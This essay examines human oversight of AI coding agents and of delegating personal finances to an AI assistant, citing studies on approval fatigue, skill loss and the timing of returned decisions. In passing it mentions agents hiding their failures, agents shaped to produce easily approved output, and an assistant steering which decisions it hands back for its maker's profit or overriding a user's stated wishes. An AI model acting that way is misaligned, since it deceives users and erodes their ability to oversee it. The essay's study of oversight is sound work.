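In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. People who know more about the task seem to delegate more of it. One instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Lee and Moray's comparison of trust and self-confidence would suggest that experts delegate less. But Anthropic had an AI model judge expertise partly by how precisely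 people wrote their instructions, and precise instructions alone may let an agent do more before it has to stop.

Anthropic also tested how well people review commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after seeing 50 or more requests.

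Approval fatigue can't be the main problem, since even fresh testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands. The testers were working on someone else's project, so they may have cared less than a programmer would about her own files. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent in the share caught compares different people. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and announced the results along with its decision to make auto mode the default.

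Even so, the gap is large enough that auto mode looks safer than inattentive approval. Anthropic responded by taking most approvals away from users. It still recommends that they review high-stakes changes themselves, though no part of auto mode was meant to make them better at that review.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that it does. Their argument goes roughly like this:

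1. Agents make mistakes that developers can't fully anticipate in testing, so somebody has to oversee them while they work.
2. Developers leave this mostly to users, who must pursue their own goals while judging a stream of plans, commands and explanations that comes faster than they can read it.
3. Regular use of AI weakens the skill, alertness and critical judgement that users need for this, so "oversight degrades the overseer".
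4. If developers train or evaluate agents on users' approvals, tired users reward output that is easy to approve. Agents then become harder to oversee, and users become less careful still.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, some for the developers of agents and others for the organisations that use them. The table gives an example of each.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
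| Decision design | The agent presents a batch of related actions for review together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors to see whether overseers catch them |
| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Overseers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | People don't oversee work if they would benefit from approving it |

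Regular work without AI is close to Bainbridge's remedy of manual control in each shift. Adaptive automation can't measure the performance of someone who only watches, and planted errors would solve this problem. Anthropic's swapped commands worked the same way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, so it would act as a performance trigger. They warn that employers could misuse these performance records to judge staff, and that overseers might learn to do well on the measure without overseeing any better. They also acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

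Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is stronger than the second, because experienced users who interrupt more may already be adapting, although more interruptions don't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

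Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom study them closely and that no screen design helps someone at the end of a long session. Auto mode makes the objection harder to answer because it replaces much of the person's judgement instead of informing it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks only for things that don't require judgement. Deciding whether an action goes beyond what a user asked for seems to require judgement, yet Anthropic's checking model was far better than the testers at catching clearly dangerous commands.

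The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight while people prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical.

The evidence for the second step comes largely from agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and others in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite developers who described the work as dull. This is evidence that people oversee agents poorly, but not that their oversight has become worse.

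The third step relies more on older automation research, including Bainbridge's argument and Endsley's work on situation awareness, and on studies of people who use AI to write or to help them decide. The fall in the testers' catch rate is some evidence from work with agents, but it happened within a single session, and a night's sleep might reverse it. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that measured how well people oversaw agents before and after months of overseeing them. They present the feedback loop in the fourth step as a possibility, and the research they cite shows only that people prefer agreeable AI systems and that agents sometimes hide their failures.

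## Whether the operator research applies to people who hand decisions to AI

Mitchell and colleagues use research on operators to explain what happens to people who oversee AI agents. But the woman never meant to oversee her assistant. She told it to run her finances so that she could stop thinking about them, and the case for giving some decisions back to her relies on an analogy with pilots and plant controllers. It goes roughly like this:

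1. Handing over decisions causes the same losses in principals as in operators, who follow events less closely and lose skill.
2. Taking some decisions back reduces those losses.
3. The losses matter to the principal.
4. Somebody can choose a good time to give decisions back.
5. Giving them back respects what the principal wants.

If all five premises hold, an assistant should sometimes leave its principal a decision it could have made itself. Research on operators is mostly about whether the losses happen and whether manual work reduces them. The other premises rarely come up for operators because their employers have settled them. An airline, for example, needs pilots who can fly, tells them when to train, and hires people who accept this.

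Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, criticise their own field for viewing people as "parts or components of work systems". That view makes some sense in a control room, where the plant has a purpose and the operator's job follows from it. The woman isn't a component in this sense, because her finances have only the purpose she gives them.

### Delegation that lasts for years

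Most of the experiments on automation lasted hours, but someone may leave their finances to an AI assistant for decades. Over that time, the loss of engagement could be worse, because skills take months to fade, or milder, because people may learn when to check the assistant's decisions. The closest long-term evidence comes from couples in which one partner handles the money.

Ward and Lynch (2019), in *On a Need-to-Know Basis*, studied how couples divide responsibility for their finances. According to McCombs School of Business' *Is Your Partner Wrecking Your Financial Literacy?*, they surveyed couples who had been together between a month and 49 years. Partners in new couples had about the same financial knowledge, and the one who took on the finances usually disliked the job less and had fewer other chores. The gap in knowledge was wider in longer relationships.

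Ward and Lynch then asked partners to make financial decisions alone, such as choosing a car loan. Those who had let their partner handle the money did worse, even when they could read expert information first. The people who had delegated the most for the longest were also the least likely to read it. The woman plans to hire an accountant if she ever needs one, but she may not know how to judge the accountant's advice, or may not look at it.

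The survey compared different couples at one time instead of following the same couples, so some of the gap may have other causes, such as older couples having grown up with different ideas about who should handle money. CU Boulder's *Having a 'household chief financial officer' can ruin financial literacy* reports that partners with little responsibility get worse over the years, while the McCombs account says only that some may.

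In an experiment that is better evidence of cause, Ward and Lynch gave people in new couples false information about what their partner was good at. Those who believed their partner was bad with money learned and remembered more about managing it. So people seem to learn less when they expect to rely on somebody else, though the experiment tested how people gain new knowledge, not whether they lose an old skill.

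Delegating even a small task can reduce attention. Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, studied customers of one South Carolina power company who no longer had to look at their bills because they paid automatically. Homes that enrolled used 4 to 6 percent more electricity on average, according to Mental Floss' *People use more electricity if they autopay their bills*, though the figure may differ elsewhere.

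Customers used more electricity because they were less aware of what it cost, even without any problem with the payments. An operator's inattention matters mostly when the machine fails. But a person who delegates decisions needs the information to decide what she wants, so her inattention can matter even when the machine works perfectly.

Operators also start from a known level of skill, because their employers train and test them, whereas nobody measured how well the woman did her tax return. Somebody who knew little about money has little skill to lose, but may miss the chance to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a more realistic length of time than most experiments. It follows learners through years of practice in which they could delegate to AI, then measures how they do without it. Those learners face evaluations, though, which give them a reason to stay in practice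 that the woman doesn't have.

### What happens when a decision comes back

People get some household decisions back by accident. When a bank replaces a payment card, subscriptions on the old card usually stop until the customer enters the new details. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used card data to study ten American subscription services. Harford (2023) reports in *Netflix and bill* that cancellations in the study rose from about 2 percent to at least 8 percent in months when a card was replaced.

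Einav and colleagues estimate that in an ordinary month, subscribers have only about an 18 percent chance of actively deciding whether to continue, which is roughly one decision every five or six months. The estimates for different services ranged from 4 to 50 percent. In their model, requiring companies to ask for an active decision every six months would cut the extra revenue they earn from inattention by 45 percent.

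This is good evidence that returning a decision to people can get them to make it. But when a card expires, doing nothing ends the subscription, so some people may have cancelled by ignoring the request. Einav and colleagues can't separate inattention from the effort of cancelling or renewing. They think inattention matters more but call their evidence circumstantial.

Deciding whether to keep a streaming service also takes little skill. The result supports returning decisions to people to restore their attention, but it provides almost no evidence about their competence. The evidence on competence still comes from the operator research, such as the short engine-monitoring experiment.

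Several recent proposals nevertheless assume that the remedy works. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which concerns medical training, calls restoring the displaced practice the most straightforward remedy "in principle". It also treats lost skill as easy to detect because doctors' results on assessments get worse, but the woman takes no assessments. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, has teams mark some tasks as "AI-restricted" so that people regularly do them alone. Neither proposal tests whether this works or how much practice people need.

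### Whether the losses matter to her

A pilot who can't fly by hand has lost a skill that passengers may need. The woman hasn't promised anyone that she can take over, and she may just want to be rid of the work. If she never reads another bank statement and is happy with the result, it isn't clear that anything has gone wrong.

There is also a good argument that returning decisions would make her worse off. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did much better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. If the assistant is better at a decision, involving her will often worsen the result and will certainly take up her time.

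This seems right for some decisions. If an assistant never misses a due date and always finds the cheaper of two otherwise identical electricity tariffs, she doesn't need to help it. She could safely lose the skill of comparing tariffs, just as she could lose the skill of working out square roots by hand.

The argument depends on being able to tell which decision is better. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, distinguishes tasks by how easily somebody can verify the result and by how far success is a matter of preference. A choice between tariffs is easy to verify and depends little on preference. Whether the woman would do better with a larger pension or a trip to see her sister depends on what she cares about. An assistant may predict her preferences well, but only she can confirm that it has.

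Comparing performance with AI to the person's performance alone can also mislead, because the person may get worse at working alone. Heydari gives an example in which performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while the person's performance alone falls from 80 to 70. The AI's apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15, even though both scores fell. After five years, the woman's assistant may decide far better than she does partly because she has stopped deciding. Testing her at that point would show how well she decides now, but not how well she could have decided if she had kept some of the work.

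So the losses matter most where the decision depends on the user's aims, or where she would be stuck without the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues worry about a principal who can delegate but can't accurately judge the outcome. To avoid this, the user needs to understand enough to notice when the assistant is serving her badly, which is far less than a pilot needs to know to land an aircraft.

### Who can choose the right time

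Engineers can measure most faults in a plant because a tank level or valve position has a right value. A ship's position also has a right value. Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* describes the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. After the ship lost its satellite signal, its navigation system estimated its position from speed and heading, and the chart kept showing the ship on course. For more than 24 hours the crew missed the growing error, despite nearby boats, lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water.

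Anyone could have checked the ship's true position at any time and measured how far off course it was. Suppose the woman told her assistant to save whatever was left each month because she wanted to buy a flat. Three years later she no longer wants one, but the transfers continue. Every transfer follows her instruction, so a system that counts errors would find none. The only evidence that the instruction is out of date is in her own mind, and she may not have thought about it.

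An assistant can therefore measure whether she opens her messages, but usually not whether it still does what she would want. It could return decisions to her when it is unsure. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system should run smoothly on routine matters and demand more thought from people when uncertainty is high, partly because constant requests lead to careless approval. This would give her the hardest decisions and none of the easy ones, which is the pattern Bainbridge warned about. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that a system should "perhaps" also give people some ordinary tasks it would otherwise delegate to AI, to maintain their skills.

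An assistant that chooses when to return decisions to the woman also has power over her, because it influences which of her affairs she thinks about and when. It could return dull bills while keeping the choice of insurer, from which its maker might earn a commission. This could happen without anyone intending it, if the maker finds that users who get fewer decisions back are less likely to leave. Einav and colleagues estimate that inattention increases the revenue of subscription services by 87 percent on average, and the assistant may well be sold by subscription too. A regulator and perhaps a union can object to a badly designed system on a pilot's behalf, but the woman would have to notice the problem herself.

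Accepting this power might be worthwhile if good timing made a large difference. Heydari's computer model gives some idea of when it would. In the model, a job has three stages, each with an AI system and a specialist who can review its work. The organisation can carry out only one review per period. Each review may correct a mistake, improve the specialist's skill and help the AI improve. Choosing each review based on how skills had developed produced 29.2 completed jobs after costs, compared with 26.6 for the best schedule fixed in advance.

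Almost all of that advantage disappeared when only the specialists could learn and the AI couldn't improve. Responding to the specialists' progress then gained less than 0.001 jobs over the best fixed schedule. When everyone could learn, a simple rotation also came within 0.03 jobs of the best fixed schedule. So if the purpose is to give people practice, a fixed schedule may lose very little. The model leaves out forgetting and assumes that the organisation knows everyone's skill exactly, so it is only weak evidence about people whose skills are fading unobserved.

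A second model shows how timing by results could go badly wrong. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, represent a person's skill as a number from 0 to 1, which rises with practice and falls with delegation. If the share of tasks delegated never changes, skill settles at

share kept ÷ (share kept + *d* × share delegated),

where *d* is how strongly delegation erodes skill compared with how strongly practice builds it. Huang and Vishnoi set *d* to 2 in their illustrations. The table adds an invented value of 0.1, for a skill that fades slowly.

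| Share of tasks the person keeps | Long-run skill if *d* = 2 | Long-run skill if *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.91 |

In the other version of the model, people delegate more whenever the AI has been doing better than they have. Almost everyone ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation. Two people who start out nearly alike can end up at opposite extremes, and a more capable AI leaves more people with no skill. An assistant that gave the woman work only while she did it well would follow much the same rule, and would take work away just as she began to need practice.

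Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a description of possible patterns, not a prediction for real people. It still gives a reason to fix the share in advance instead of letting it depend on results. It also gives a reason not to expect much from a small share, since nobody has measured *d* for household finances.

### "Handle everything"

The woman and her assistant could agree at the start on which decisions will come back to her and when. This arrangement is adaptive, because the system returns the decisions by itself on the agreed dates, but she chose the trigger, which removes much of the assistant's power over timing. However, she told it to handle everything, and a schedule she never asked for would go against that instruction.

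There is a serious case for simply following the instruction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) that many people would rather leave decisions about health or retirement to an institution they trust, and may be willing to pay a lot to do so. Forcing them to decide is a kind of paternalism, although people usually think of active choice as its opposite. An assistant that sends the woman her April bills for her own good is paternalistic in the same way.

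An appeal to what she would want on reflection is also easy to abuse. The assistant can only guess what she would want if she understood the likely effects, including that in five years she may be unable to judge an insurance policy. If it may overrule what she says because a wiser version of her would disagree, she can't prove it wrong, since it can dismiss any objection as unreflective.

On the other hand, her instruction may not settle the question. One person might say "handle everything" because he has just lost his wife and can't face a bill this year, and another because she hates paperwork, though she would be horrified to lose track of her pension. Both probably meant to say who should do the work now, not whether they want to be able to do it later.

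To avoid guessing, the assistant could start by listing a few kinds of decision and asking which, if any, she would like to make herself now and then. At that point she is already deciding how much to delegate, and she still knows her finances well enough to answer sensibly. Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, calls a similar approach "simplified active choosing", in which an institution asks people to choose but lets them decline and take a default. If she answers "none", the assistant should handle everything.

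People seem to have some idea of how they will behave later. Einav and colleagues describe a field experiment with a European newspaper in which people were less likely to sign up for a subscription that renewed automatically than for one that ended by itself, apparently because they expected to forget about it. Adrian Ward advises couples to discuss at the start who will handle the money and how involved the other partner should be.

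Asking also has weaknesses. She may tap through the question as quickly as she accepted the 200-pound limit, and she can't know in advance how much a skill will matter to her. The company writes the question and picks the default, so it can influence the answer. Sunstein thinks the choice between requiring a decision and respecting a wish not to decide depends largely on how burdensome deciding is and how harmful mistakes would be. Asking once at the start takes little effort, while asking again every month takes more and probably achieves less.

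The right response is less clear when April comes and she tells the assistant to just pay the bills. Her earlier agreement was more considered, but the later instruction is hers too, and she may have a good reason. The assistant should probably pay them and leave the schedule in place for May, so that one busy evening doesn't end the arrangement. She can still cancel the schedule whenever she wants. An airline can insist that a pilot practise because other people's safety depends on it, but her ability to compare insurance policies affects hardly anyone else.

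### Forty decisions a month

Some invented numbers show roughly what each arrangement would do. Suppose the woman's finances involve 40 decisions a month, or 480 a year, and the assistant gets 2 percent of them wrong. If it made them all, it would make 9.6 mistakes a year. She could use one of three arrangements:

- **Her own choice.** She can take back any decision at any time. Operators rarely switch, so suppose she does this once in the year, for five decisions.
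- **System-timed return.** The assistant gives her ten decisions whenever she has opened no statements for two months. Suppose this happens four times.
- **A schedule agreed in advance.** She makes four of the decisions every month, in rotation.

If she makes a decision herself, she won't see what the assistant would have got wrong. So suppose the assistant also records its choice and shows it to her after she has decided, and that she recognises every mistake. On the schedule, she makes 4 × 12 = 48 decisions and can expect to see 48 × 0.02 = 0.96 mistakes.

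| Arrangement | Decisions she makes in a year | Assistant mistakes she sees | Mistakes she doesn't see | Chance that she sees none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own choice | 5 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 90% |
| System-timed return | 40 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 45% |
| Schedule | 48 | 0.96 | 8.6 | 38% |

The schedule gives her nearly ten times as much practice as she would choose for herself, but she still misses about nine in ten of the assistant's mistakes. The share of mistakes she sees can't exceed the share of decisions she takes back. To see half the mistakes, she would have to make 240 decisions a year, and the assistant would save her only half the work.

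Checking catches many more mistakes in the same time. If a decision takes her ten minutes and checking one takes a minute, the 48 decisions on the schedule take eight hours a year, in which she could instead check all 480 of the assistant's decisions. Even if she recognised only half the mistakes, she would catch 4.8 a year, five times as many as on the schedule. But how many she recognises probably depends on how much she has practised, and people lose attention when they check hundreds of correct payments.

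Practice also leads to extra mistakes. If she is rusty and gets 5 percent of her decisions wrong, she will make an average of 2.4 mistakes in 48 decisions, where the assistant would have made about one. She would avoid some of these if she saw the assistant's choice before any money moved. She could also practise on decisions that are easy to reverse, although paying small bills may not prepare her to choose a pension.

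The schedule works better if the assistant repeats its mistakes. Suppose the same 40 decisions come up every month, and the assistant keeps paying for a gym that she left in January. The rotation covers all 40 decisions in ten months, so she will have come across the gym payment by the end of October. If she instead chooses which decisions to take back, and takes back only five, she has a one in eight chance of picking the gym payment.

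These figures don't include the transfers to savings for a flat she no longer wants, because the assistant makes them correctly. She would notice them only if the schedule included deciding how much to save, which she could do once a quarter in place of one of the bills.
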